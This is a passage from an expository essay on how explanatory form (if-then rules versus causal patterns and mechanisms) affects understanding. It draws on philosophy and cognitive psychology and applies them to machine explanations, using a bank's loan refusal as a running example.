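# How the form of an explanation affects understanding: if-then rules, causal patterns and their use in machine explanations

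## Explanation, understanding and how understanding is tested

An explanation is an attempt to make something easier to understand, usually by answering a question such as "why did this happen?" or "how does this work?". Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what makes an explanation good. Psychologists study how an explanation affects the person who receives it, and whether that effect depends on its form. An explanation can place an event under a general rule, trace the series of causes that led to it, or answer one specific question about it, and people may learn more from one form than from another. Programmers face the same choice when they build software that must explain its decisions, for example to a customer whom a bank's system has turned down.

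The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining. The explainer gives the explanation and the explainee receives it. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a paper on automated feedback for students, distinguishes explanation as a process, in which knowledge passes from explainer to explainee, from explanation as a product, which is the answer to a why-question. Form, or structure, belongs to the product. It is the way an explanation arranges its facts, and the facts themselves are its content.

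Psychologists came to the subject late. In *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* (1998), the philosopher Wilson and the psychologist Keil still ranked explanation among the least explored topics in the cognitive sciences. Interest grew within a decade, which Lombrozo (2006) attributed partly to theories of concepts that gave explanation a central place, supported by experiments in which explanations helped people learn categories. Psychologists had also come to recognise how strongly prior causal knowledge influences learning.

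### One refused loan, four explanations

Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan to Mara, who earns £30,000 a year and already owes £15,000. The bank could explain the refusal to her in any of these ways:

- By an if-then rule, which gives conditions under which an outcome always follows: if an applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of yearly income, the bank refuses the loan.
- By a causal chain: Mara lost two months' work in the spring, lived on her credit card, and so ran up debts that pushed the system's estimate of her risk past the bank's limit.
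- By a purpose, which makes it a functional explanation: the bank turns down heavily indebted applicants in order to keep its losses from unpaid loans low.
- By a counterfactual, a statement of how things would have gone had some condition been different: had Mara owed £3,000 less, the bank would have lent her the money.

All four explanations can be true at once, but Mara can do different things with them. She can use the rule to work out that her sister, who earns £20,000 and owes £9,000, will be refused too. But she can't be sure from the rule that paying off £3,000 will get her the loan, because the rule may leave out other grounds for refusal. She can be sure of that from the counterfactual, but it is useless to her sister. The causal chain shows Mara where the trouble started but doesn't include a figure for the bank's limit. She might guess from the purpose that a guarantor would help,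 since a guarantor also protects the bank from losses.

So the four explanations differ in content as well as form, which makes the effect of form hard to isolate. If explainees do better with the rule than with the causal chain, the if-then wording may have helped them, or the 40 per cent figure may have. A fair comparison has to give everyone the same facts. For instance, the bank could print its 40 per cent limit as a sentence for some customers and as a table for others. Comparisons between a rule and a causal story rarely keep the content the same.

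Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are closely related. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of research on machine explanation, distinguishes contrastive explanations, which describe why one event occurred but not another, from counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change in the input that would have produced the other result.

### How explaining differs from predicting and understanding

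Wilson and Keil define an explanation of a phenomenon as "an apparently successful attempt to increase the understanding of that phenomenon". Because the success need only be apparent, a failed attempt may still count as an explanation if it seems, at least for a while, to help some group of people.

They then distinguish explaining from predicting. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in any detail why it does. Similarly, someone may know that a red sky at night means good weather tomorrow and know nothing more about it. A person who can explain why the car starts can also predict what will happen if a part is missing or the temperature plunges, and perhaps something about lawnmowers as well. But successful predictions, however many, do not add up to an explanation.

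People can often explain an outcome that they could not have predicted. The crew of a swordfishing boat cannot predict the price their catch will fetch, but they can easily explain why it fell once they learn that a bigger boat landed a huge cargo just before them. Wilson and Keil compare such explanations to a pair of glasses, which help the wearer see what is going on without making the future much clearer. A test of understanding therefore has to distinguish people who understand an outcome from people who merely have a ready story. As a partial answer, Wilson and Keil hold that anyone who really can explain an outcome can at least say what would have happened in certain other circumstances.

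In their scheme, understanding lies between prediction and explanation. It includes some sense of how and why things happen, but much of it is tacit. This is why people who can tie their shoes may be unable to explain how, and why great athletes often make poor coaches. A test that relies on explainees' own words will therefore miss some of what they understand.

### The shallows of explanation

Everyday explanations have little depth. Nearly every car owner can give some reason why the engine starts, but few can answer the next two or three questions. Wilson and Keil call this the "shallows" of explanation. In Keil's laboratory, many college students claimed to know every step in how toilets, contact lenses or bicycle derailleurs work. When the researchers asked for the steps, a large share could not give a coherent account and left out critical causal mechanisms. Wilson and Keil give no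 figures, but this is an early report of what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do.

Wilson and Keil argue that people's explanations are shallow because people mostly lack the detailed theories that deeper ones would need. They consider two other possible reasons. The first is that people know more than they say and keep their explanations short out of politeness or convention. Wilson and Keil reply that people's explanations are just as shallow when they explain things to themselves. The second is that memory cannot hold so much detail at once. They reply that people have for millennia remembered long stories with complicated causal plots. This reply is weaker than the first, because a storyteller gives the listener all the causal links, whereas someone explaining a derailleur has to find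 them. Wilson and Keil allow that the two tasks might make very different demands, but say only that they see no sign of it.

If explanations are this thin, it is odd that they work so well. Wilson and Keil explain this partly by a division of cognitive labour, in which experts know the missing detail and ordinary people have a rough idea of which experts know it. Even preschool children have some sense of who knows what. The researchers told them that one man knows all about why magnets stick together and another all about why a china lamp breaks when it falls, then asked who would know more about why a television picture goes fuzzy in a thunderstorm. The children tended to choose the magnet expert, grouping electricity with magnetism, though they almost certainly knew nothing about how either works.

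The rest of the solution is a set of loose expectations about what sort of explanation fits what sort of thing. Young children accept that a red tyre is a tyre but doubt that a red seagull is a seagull, so they seem to sense that colour matters more to natural kinds than to manufactured ones. Such expectations let people choose between explanations without knowing the mechanism, meaning the parts and intermediate steps by which a cause produces its effect. Two people can therefore understand the same explanation quite differently, depending on what each already expects.

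Wilson and Keil also doubt that explanation has a single essence, since a mathematician's proof and the reason someone will be late for dinner have very little in common. In a later essay, *Explaining Explanation*, they ask whether the same mental activity could be involved in understanding a rebellious teenager and understanding how a principle of quantum physics sets the minimum size of black holes. If not, we should not expect one form of explanation to be best for everything.

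### Keil's 2006 review and what others cite it for

In his 2006 review, *Explanation and Understanding*, Keil sorts explanations by their causal pattern, their subject domain and the explainer's stance (treating something as a mere physical object, say, or as having a purpose), and he holds that these differences affect how people think. Explanations are always incomplete, laypeople's often dramatically so, and the gaps are hard to notice. People have a skeletal sense of the world's causal structure, much of it implicit. They supplement this by knowing how to draw on what others know, and they are good at building explanations on the spot from whatever the situation offers. Keil also notes that ages and cultures differ in the explanatory schemes they prefer, but that hardly any group lacks a kind of scheme altogether. If he is right, a group's preference for one form of explanation is poor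 evidence that it cannot use another.

Other researchers cite the review for a surprising variety of purposes. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (Naidoo, 2023) uses its classification to argue about whether AI systems can count as agents. Naidoo's summary includes four causal patterns and adds a further heading for explanations laden with value or emotion. Naidoo also credits Keil with the view that explanations usually contain more than theories do. This seems to conflict with the 1998 paper, in which theories go deeper than explanations, though both claims could be true if an explanation draws a little from each of several bodies of knowledge.

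*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites Keil's review for the claim that human explanations typically appeal to counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are not among the three headings Keil uses to sort explanations, so a reader who knew the review only from that citation would have a lopsided idea of it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US military research agency DARPA, lists it among the key articles in the psychology of explanation but attaches no claim to it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites it as one example of how philosophy has influenced psychologists.

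None of these citations credits Keil with a case for if-then rules, and his own summary of the review does not mention rules. Yet Lage and colleagues, who cite him, ran their experiments on explanations that consist entirely of such rules. If anything, Keil suggested the opposite in 1998, when he and Wilson wrote that laws figure in many scientific explanations but seem, at first sight, to play little role in everyday ones. Tim Miller's review of the social sciences for AI researchers, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), similarly reports that most camps no longer accept the older philosophical model, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws, as a theory of everyday explanation. But these claims are about the explanations people ordinarily give, and someone who would never think of offering a rule might still learn a good deal from one.

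### Local and global explanations, and fidelity

Explanations of computer systems also differ in scope. A global explanation covers a system's behaviour across all the cases it handles, while a local explanation covers one decision, or decisions on very similar cases. Mara's counterfactual is local. The 40 per cent rule is global if it holds for every applicant and local if it holds only for applicants who resemble Mara, so the form of an explanation does not determine its scope. Lage and colleagues likewise note that a decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules, can be the whole of a system or can approximate a more complex system for cases close to a particular one.

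Local explanations, which address a particular case, are easier to produce than a complete account of the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) gives this as one reason to take contrastive explanations, which are local, seriously. However, people tend to apply what they learn about one case to cases it may not fit, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) names overconfidence as a possible result. The same paper cautions that a counterfactual shows only where the system's decision changes, unless it comes from a causal model. For example, the bank's system would have given Mara her loan if she had £3,000 less debt, but that is no evidence that owing £3,000 less would make her more likely to repay.

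Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually computes. When the explanation is the system, as with a decision set that makes the decisions itself, fidelity is perfect. Otherwise, researchers can estimate it by counting how often the explanation and the system agree. Suppose the bank's real system weighs fifty facts about each applicant, and the 40 per cent rule gives the same answer on 920 of 1,000 past applications. The rule's fidelity is then 92 per cent, but the 80 disagreements could all concern self-employed applicants, for whom the rule would be a poor guide.

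A single percentage also doesn't distinguish unsound explanations from incomplete ones, a distinction Lage and colleagues draw when describing an earlier experiment on recommendation systems. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true, and complete if it contains the whole truth. If the bank also refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the 40 per cent rule could be sound but incomplete.

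### Measures of understanding

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation helped is to ask people, usually by having them rate their satisfaction on a numbered scale. Lage and colleagues had people rate each explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard to use) after they had answered a question and before they learned whether the answer was right. Ratings show whether people like an explanation and find it comfortable to work with, which matters if they are free to ignore it, but they cannot show that anyone understood it. The feeling of understanding can mislead, which *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation* notes as a problem for any theory of understanding. It misled Keil's students about derailleurs. People are unreliable even about whether they have learned anything. Wilson and Keil describe an experiment in which four-year-olds learned Japanese counting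 words very well and then often said that they had always known them.

In a recall test, the explainee repeats the explanation, perhaps after a delay. Good recall shows that the explainee took in the content and remembered it. But Mara could recite the 40 per cent rule word for word without knowing whether her student loan counts as a debt.

In a transfer test, people apply what they learned to cases that the explanation did not mention. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests a measure that suits these tests. Roughly, people understand something more deeply the more explanation-seeking questions they can answer about it, and the more varied those questions are. But people can also do well because of prior knowledge. A former bank clerk, for example, would do well on new loan cases with no explanation at all. Lage and colleagues dealt with this problem by inventing aliens, whose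 tastes in food and reactions to medicine no participant could know beforehand. They also made every question about a different alien to discourage participants from generalising between questions, so their results provide little evidence about transfer.

In forward simulation, a person predicts what a system will decide for a given case. This suits machine explanation well because the system's decision is the right answer, so nobody has to grade an essay. But Wilson and Keil's driver, who knows that the car will start but not why, would pass such a test. Someone who notices that a bank refuses four applicants in five would also pass, scoring 80 per cent by answering "refused" every time. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that sees the cases without the explanation. Mueller and colleagues consider prediction tasks a promising way to study people's mental models of an AI system,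 provided that interviews follow.

A low score is ambiguous too. The explainee may have misunderstood the explanation, or may have understood it and still answered wrongly because its fidelity was poor. The second possibility does not arise in the study by Lage and colleagues, because they wrote the explanations by hand and asked questions that participants could answer from the explanation in front of them. Their accuracy scores measure how well people can use a rule while looking at it, not whether they would remember it or whether a real system would follow it.

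In counterfactual simulation, people must say what change to a case would alter the system's decision. This test comes closest to the ability Wilson and Keil expect of anyone who can explain an outcome, and it is harder to pass by habit because people can't just answer "refused". Some studies use an easier version. Lage and colleagues named the change themselves and asked only whether it would change the correctness of the system's recommendation. Someone guessing would get this yes-or-no question right half the time. Even the full version tests whether people know where the system draws the line between decisions, which they can know without any idea why the designers put it there.

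The two kinds of simulation also favour different forms of explanation. A global rule is almost a set of instructions for forward simulation, and a counterfactual explanation already contains one answer to a counterfactual question. If the bank gives Mara a counterfactual explanation, she can simply repeat it to name a change that would have got her the loan, but she may still have to guess about her sister.

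## The case for explaining by general rule

Mara can use the bank's 40 per cent rule to work out that the bank will refuse her sister too, but the story of how she lost work in the spring doesn't help her with that. People who favour explaining by rule hold that explaining a case means showing that it falls under a generalisation, which the person who receives the explanation can then apply to cases the explainer never mentioned.

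This view combines a philosophical claim about what an explanation is with a psychological claim about what explanations are good for. The philosophical claim is older and more precise. But even if it is right, people might learn better from something other than a rule, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

### Laws plus conditions

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury inside has more room. Then the mercury warms too, and it rises because it expands much more than glass does. Some statements in this explanation describe particular conditions, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat. Together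 they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). It has a simple form:

- L₁, …, Lᵣ: general laws
- C₁, …, Cₖ: particular conditions
- Therefore E: the explanandum

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The statement being explained must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the laws, the premises must be open to test, and they must be true. The bank's refusal of Mara's application fits this form. The bank refuses every applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income; Mara's debts are half her income; therefore the bank refuses Mara.

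A law has to be more than a true generalisation, though. Hempel's example of one that is true but explains nothing is that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he could not say exactly what separates laws from such accidents, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. The bank's rule is hardly a law of nature, since the bank could change it tomorrow, but it would cover anyone who applied today, which is all Mara needs to reason about her sister. The school board generalisation doesn't support that kind of reasoning, because joining the board would not have made anyone bald.

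In this model, explanation and prediction have the same form, and differ only in whether E is already known when someone supplies the premises. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it to predict the event beforehand. By that standard, Wilson and Keil's fishing crew, who could explain the fall in price but not foresee it, had an incomplete explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim also consider it incomplete to say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

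In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later distinguished harmless gaps in explanations from serious ones. "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" leaves out a law that anyone could fill in. Freud's explanation of his own slip of the pen has a more serious gap. In September he wrote "October 20th" in his notes, and he attributed this to a wish that a patient due on that date would come sooner. Even if we grant a law that slips express wishes, it follows only that he would make some slip expressing the wish, not this particular one.

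An explanation can also meet all the model's requirements and still mislead the person who gets it. Hempel imagines someone heating and stretching a copper rod at the same time. Either the law about heating or the law about stretching is enough to entail that the rod lengthens. Similarly, the debt rule would completely explain Mara's refusal even if a recent bankruptcy would still keep her from getting a loan after she paid off her debts.

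### Rules that predict without explaining

Two well-known counterexamples suggest that deducing a fact from a law is not enough to explain it. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the shadow. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. The second example, from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so we can deduce that he won't, but the pills don't explain why.

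Someone given the pill rule as an explanation could correctly predict the outcome for every man who takes the pills, and still believe that a man who stopped would be at risk of pregnancy. Many philosophers conclude that the model leaves out causation. Some think it still describes part of what an explanation needs, while others think it is entirely wrong about the purpose of explaining.

Keil instead doubts that the model describes how either scientists or laypeople explain things, and he and Wilson had already noted that laws seem to play only a small part in everyday explanation. A standard example of the problem is "my knee hit the desk, and that made the inkwell tip over", which seems a perfectly good explanation although it includes no law. Wilson and Keil use the phrase "shadows of explanation" for philosophers' past efforts to define the essence of explanation.

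Hempel replied that the word "made" tacitly commits the speaker to some regularity that links knocks to spills. Without that commitment, the speaker would be describing a mere sequence of events. He compared his model to the formal theory of proof in mathematics, which provides a standard for judging proofs even though mathematicians often skip steps. He likewise did not intend his model to describe how working scientists phrase their explanations.

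This is a good defence of the model as a standard, but it gives up most of what a psychologist would want from the model. If the law can stay tacit, an explanation that leaves it out may be acceptable and still be useless to someone who doesn't know the law. We can't tell from the model whether stating the law would have helped that person, so we need evidence about how people use general patterns.

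### Explanation for Export

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, studied functional explanations such as "we have hearts because they pump blood". They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates short stories, each followed by a why-question and several possible answers to accept or reject. In one story, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves. She enlarges all the caves because tourists like echoes and larger caves echo more. In a second version, she doesn't know about the echoes but notices that visitors prefer the large caves, so she enlarges the rest. In a third, she enlarges the caves by accident while making them safer.

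The students then judged whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was a good answer to why Sally's caves are large. Across all the stories, they accepted functional answers like this one 86 per cent of the time when the owner had the function in mind, 50 per cent when she was only following her customers' taste, and 17 per cent when the change was an accident. The results did not detectably differ between stories about animals' body parts, manufactured objects and natural objects such as caves.

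The 50 per cent figure is interesting because in that version the echoes did cause the caves to be large. Without echoes, the large caves would not have been popular, and Sally would have left the others alone. Perhaps half the students had missed this, so Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students similar stories and asked them directly whether the change would have happened without the useful effect. They answered correctly 81 per cent of the time but accepted the functional explanation only 53 per cent of the time, so many students who understood the story still rejected the explanation.

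That left two possible reasons. People might want somebody to have intended the function, or they might want the case to fit a general pattern, and Sally's blind imitation of her visitors' taste is an unusual way for caves to become large. Natural selection helps distinguish these reasons because it is a familiar pattern that involves no intention. Another 36 students read about cases such as lemurs with large eyes. They accepted the functional explanation 94 per cent of the time when natural selection had produced the trait and 78 per cent when human breeders had, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people do not require an intention, although, as Lombrozo and Carey admit, the students may have been used to hearing evolution described this way.

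Their fourth experiment tested generality directly. Thirty-six people each read one of two stories like the second version of Sally's. In one, Fred, a genetic engineer, gives all his weed-eating gophers pointy claws because that kind sells best. He does not know that his customers like the claws because they damage weed roots. Another 36 people read two similar stories first. Those given the claws story, for example, had already read that Fred chose the gophers' appetites and noses to suit his customers' taste. In the first group, 21 people (58 per cent) accepted functional answers, such as "because the pointy claws damage weed roots", compared with 29 (81 per cent) in the second.

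This is suggestive, but acceptance of plain mechanistic answers, such as that Fred had genetically modified the gophers, also rose, from 75 to 97 per cent. Lombrozo and Carey note that the repeated stories made every cause in them look general. That may be so, but readers may also have grown more comfortable with this kind of story by the third one. A control group of 18 people who read repeated accident stories showed no increase, but that is only weak evidence against this, because the functional answer in those stories was wrong from the start and a comfortable reader would still have rejected it.

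The last experiment, with 36 students, avoids this problem because nobody saw repeated stories before judging the explanation. Students who accepted the functional explanation later gave a similar story a plausibility rating of 6.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.50 among those who rejected it. Accepting the other answers had no such relation to plausibility. The difference is small, but we would expect it if people accept a functional explanation when they think that sort of thing happens regularly.

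Lombrozo and Carey use these results to develop a hypothesis they call Explanation for Export. They propose that the purpose of explaining is to supply information that people can carry over to new cases to predict or change what happens. This would explain why we blame a forest fire on an unattended campfire and not on oxygen. The fire needed both, but oxygen is always there, so knowing about the campfire is more useful for predicting or preventing other fires.

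Lombrozo and Carey acknowledge that the hypothesis goes well beyond their data. They measured which explanations people accepted, not what people learned from them. None of the answers stated the pattern that was supposed to make it acceptable, such as "Fred copies whatever sells". The experiments therefore support the idea that people want a regularity behind an explanation, but a good explainer might still leave it unstated.

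### Taking an explanation to new cases

There is more direct evidence that people apply the explanations they receive to new cases. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* describes a study in which Bob Rehder invented categories, such as "Kehoe ants", so that participants would have no prior knowledge of them. Participants learned that one ant had a new property and judged whether another ant would have it too. Without an explanation, they relied on how similar the two ants were overall. When they were told that a particular feature caused the property, overall similarity hardly mattered, and they expected other ants with that feature to have the property.

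Participants used the explanation much as Mara uses the bank's rule. But Rehder gave them a statement about a cause, so someone who prefers causal explanations could also cite the result as support.

People also do this with explanations they think of themselves. If tuna and herring have a disease, novices expect to find it in wolffish, which resemble them, more than in dolphins. Fishing experts can guess that tuna catch it by eating infected herring, so they expect it in dolphins, which also eat herring.

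Explaining material to themselves helps students most, and most reliably, on transfer problems, which differ from the ones they practised. Lombrozo reports that third- and fifth-graders who practised sums like 7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __ were more likely to solve new problems involving subtraction if they had been prompted to explain the material to themselves. Self-explanations help most when they connect the material to general principles, and merely identifying the right principle helps somewhat.

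These learners were doing the explaining themselves, so their results are weaker evidence for giving people rules. In another study, eighth-graders who explained a text about the circulatory system to themselves did better on a later test than those who read it twice, even though their explanations were often wrong. If wrong explanations help, much of the benefit must come from the effort of producing them, and a person who receives a finished rule doesn't make that effort.

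Explaining can also mislead people. Lombrozo argues in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* that explaining steers people towards broad and simple patterns, "for better or for worse". Joseph Williams and Lombrozo had people study robots of two invented kinds. An obvious feature sorted most of the robots correctly, and a subtler one sorted all of them. People who explained why each robot belonged to its kind found the subtler rule more often than people who only described the robots. But when Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder used material in which the apparent pattern had exceptions, explaining made people learn worse, because they kept applying the pattern to cases it didn't fit.

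A bank's customers could make the same mistake. A customer looking for a broad pattern may apply the 40 per cent rule to her self-employed brother without thinking, even if the rule fits self-employed people badly.

### What people infer from a rule

To use a rule, the explainee has to draw conclusions from it. Take the rule "if there is a lightning storm, there is a forest fire". Someone might draw four inferences from it, of which two are valid:

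| Inference | What the person learns | What the person concludes | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | There was a storm | There was a fire | Yes |
| Modus tollens | There was no fire | There was no storm | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | There was a fire | There was a storm | No |
| Denying the antecedent | There was no storm | There was no fire | No |

Most people make the modus ponens inference easily. Modus tollens is harder, and many people also make the two invalid inferences. The psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne explain this by the possibilities that people imagine. On hearing the rule, people first think of a storm together with a fire, which is enough for modus ponens. For modus tollens, they must also imagine a night with neither. If they imagine only those two possibilities, storms and fires always occur together, so the invalid inferences seem as good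 as the valid ones.

Thinking of a fire without a storm, or a storm without a fire, can also change the inferences people draw. The rule allows fires without storms, so a person who thinks of one is right to stop making the invalid inferences. But it excludes storms without fires, so someone who takes that possibility seriously either no longer fully believes the rule or has assumed an unstated condition.

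### When a condition is missing

People who hear "if there was a lightning storm there was a forest fire", and then that there was a storm, mostly conclude that there was a fire. In 1989 Byrne found that far fewer people draw this kind of conclusion if they also hear a second conditional, such as "if there were dry leaves on the forest floor there was a forest fire", because they realise that the leaves might have been wet. They are also less likely to infer from the absence of a fire that there was no storm (modus tollens), since damp leaves could explain it. Psychologists call this the suppression effect.

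This result is odd by the strict rules of logic, since adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid. But the people in these experiments reasonably took the second conditional as a hint that the first was true only under certain conditions, as it is in real forests. In Hempel's terms, the lightning rule was elliptical, meaning that it left out a condition, and Byrne's second sentence drew attention to the omission.

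Other causes have the opposite effect. Rumain and colleagues (1983) studied rules like "if it rained, the lawn was wet". Many people who are told this rule and that the lawn was wet conclude that it rained. Far fewer do so if they are also told "if the sprinkler was on, the lawn was wet", and fewer conclude from the absence of rain that the lawn was dry. Both inferences are invalid, so suppressing them improves people's reasoning. An explainer can therefore help keep people from reading too much into a rule by mentioning another way to reach the same outcome.

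People also tend to discount one cause once they know of another. Someone who sees that her lawn is wet may credit her new sprinkler, then hear that it rained overnight and decide the sprinkler had nothing to do with it, although both may have watered the grass. Some discounting is reasonable. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each have an independent 50 per cent chance on any night, and either is sure to wet the lawn. A wet lawn then raises the chance that the sprinkler ran to two-thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.75). Hearing about the rain should lower that chance only to a half, so she would be wrong to rule the sprinkler out.

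Suppression also occurs when people think of a missing condition themselves, so a true rule can fail to persuade. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income, with no exceptions. Mara tells her sister this, but her sister remembers that their uncle has offered to guarantee her loan. If she thinks a guarantor might make the difference, she won't conclude that the bank will refuse her, and she won't be willing to act on the rule.

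The explainer can remove the sister's doubt by adding the condition to the rule: "if an applicant's debts exceed 40 per cent of income, the bank refuses the loan, whether or not anyone guarantees it". This works whenever the explainer knows which conditions the explainee is likely to think of, and the ease of adding a condition is an advantage of rules. However, the explainer has to say how the condition affects the outcome. If the bank only mentioned guarantors, it would raise the doubt in customers who had never thought of them. And since different people think of different conditions, a rule that covered them all could become very long.

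The explainer could instead weaken the rule to "the bank usually refuses". Hempel allowed for explanations of this kind, in which a law makes the outcome highly probable without guaranteeing it. For instance, penicillin explains a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection if most patients who take it recover. The weaker rule remains true despite occasional exceptions, but Mara's sister could not tell from it whether she was an exception.

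### When a case contradicts the rule

Sometimes the explainee meets an actual exception. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond. In one scenario, people read that a drink gives you energy if it contains sugar, and that a particular drink contains sugar. Then they learn, as a certain fact, that it gave no energy. They can restore consistency by giving up the rule or by denying that the drink contained sugar, and neither choice is logically better.

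In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such conflicts in their own words. Of the 499 explanations that the researchers could classify, 416 (83 per cent) implied changing or dropping a rule, and the other 83 implied that a particular fact was wrong. In the second experiment, 60 people received a ready-made explanation, for example that a wet match gives neither light nor smoke, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. Of their 483 responses, 413 (86 per cent) changed a rule or several statements together, and the rest changed only facts.

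People were readier to doubt the rule than the case, but the way the experiments were designed encouraged this. Participants were always asked why something expected had not happened, which invites an answer about special circumstances. In the second experiment, the explanation they were given was an exception to the rule, and they learned that it came from a trustworthy source. The rules were also everyday generalisations, such as that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and people know these have exceptions. They might be less ready to doubt a bank's written policy.

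The scoring used by Vasileiou and colleagues also counts both dropping a rule and refining it as large revisions, on the grounds that a rule holds more information than a single fact. But someone who drops the rule that a struck match gives light has lost something useful, while someone who changes it to "a struck match gives light if it is dry" has a better rule.

In their third experiment, they replaced each general rule with several specific ones and counted how many statements another 60 people changed. For example, participants might read that orange juice gives Tom energy if it contains sugar, with matching statements for cola and for a woman called Sarah. They then learned that the orange juice had not given Tom energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. In scenarios of this simplest type, one change would have restored consistency, but people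 made 2.14 on average. In the most complex type, where at most two changes were needed, they made 3.81. Overall, 67 per cent of responses changed more than necessary, though this measure differs too much from the earlier ones to compare the percentages.

Vasileiou and colleagues emphasise that people revise more than they need to, but some of the extra changes look sensible. If Tom has a metabolic disorder, cola probably won't give him energy either, so someone who has understood the explanation should also change the statement about cola, but not the statements about Sarah. We can't tell from the averages which of these changes people made, but at least some people seem to have applied the exception to new cases, as they would a rule.

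Suppose Mara hears that the same bank gave a loan to a neighbour whose debts are half his income. She will more likely decide that the rule has an exception than that her neighbour is wrong about his debts. Until she knows what the exception is, she can't rely on the rule for her sister. If the bank explains that it makes an exception for people who have banked there for ten years, she can use the rule again.

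## The case for explaining by causal pattern and mechanism

Even when Mara knows that the bank makes an exception for customers of ten years' standing, she doesn't know why. Suppose the bank trusts these customers because it has watched them pay their bills for years. If Mara knew that, she could guess that her sister's spotless rent record might help too, although no rule she has heard mentions rent. People who favour causal explanations hold that we understand an event when we see what produced it and how its causes fit together. They argue that this knowledge lets us handle cases that no rule covers.

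The strict philosophical form of this view is that someone understands a phenomenon if and only if she knows its causes, and that only an explanation can give her that knowledge. *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation* describes this position and argues against it. One attraction of the view is that it easily rules out the flagpole and birth control explanations, because the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height and the pills don't prevent a pregnancy when a man takes them.

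The story of the nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, retold in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (Vasil and Lombrozo, 2022), shows why a mechanism can be more useful than a rule. In the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital, about 10 per cent of mothers died of puerperal fever, compared with less than 4 per cent in the Second Clinic. Women already had a good rule, which was to give birth in the Second Clinic, and they begged to be admitted there. But nobody could use that rule to make the First Clinic safer. Semmelweis discovered that the First Clinic's doctors went from autopsies to deliveries with matter from corpses on their hands, while the Second Clinic's midwives did not. He made the doctors wash their hands, and cases of fever fell. Anyone who knows how the doctors spread the fever can also predict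 that sterile gloves would help and that moving the same doctors to another building would not.

### Four causal patterns

Keil's 2006 review distinguishes four common arrangements of causes and effects, which Naidoo summarises. With an arrow for "causes", they look like this:

- Common cause: infection → fever; infection → cough; infection → rash
- Common effect: bad harvest → revolt; new tax → revolt; weak king → revolt
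- Linear chain: lost work → credit-card debt → high risk estimate → refused loan
- Causal homeostasis: light bones → flight → safe nests → more surviving chicks with light bones → flight, and so on round again

Diagnoses often have the common-cause pattern. A doctor who sees a fever can infer an infection and then expect a cough. She can also predict that bringing down the fever won't stop the cough, while curing the infection will stop both. The same pattern can explain coincidences. *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure* (Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne, 1995) repeats an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which a group of actors all fall ill after dining together. They might have caught separate diseases, but bad food is more likely. A common effect cannot explain a coincidence in this way.

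Historians often describe several causes that converge on one event, such as a new tax, a bad harvest and a weak king that contribute to a revolt. If the causes are independent, a historian who learns about the tax learns nothing about the harvest. Once she knows that the revolt happened, though, evidence for one cause can reasonably lower her confidence in another, as with the rain and the sprinkler. She can't conclude that the revolt would not have happened without the tax, because the harvest and the weak king might have been enough.

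In a chain, breaking any link prevents the outcome if nothing else would have caused it. If Mara had lived on savings instead of her credit card, losing work would not have led the bank to refuse her the loan. The later links also make the earlier ones irrelevant. Once the bank's system has the figure for her debts, its risk estimate is the same whether she ran them up through lost work or on holidays.

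Causal homeostasis explains why a group of properties stays together, rather than how one event came about. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar bird has light bones can guess that it flies and perhaps that it nests in trees. Predicting what would happen if one of the properties changed is harder. Naidoo points out that removing one part of a complex system may change how the remaining parts work, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the result to each part.

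All these inferences depend on having the right diagram, and people sometimes add to the one they are given. For example, smoking damages people's lungs and costs them money. If we already know that Lisa smokes, hearing that she is short of money gives us no further reason to expect bad lungs. This follows from the Markov condition, an assumption that lets us ignore most other facts about a thing once we know its direct causes. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes experiments by Park and Sloman in which people reasoned this way about lungs and money. But when the two effects were lung damage and blood vessel damage, people thought lung damage was more likely if the smoker's blood vessels were damaged too.

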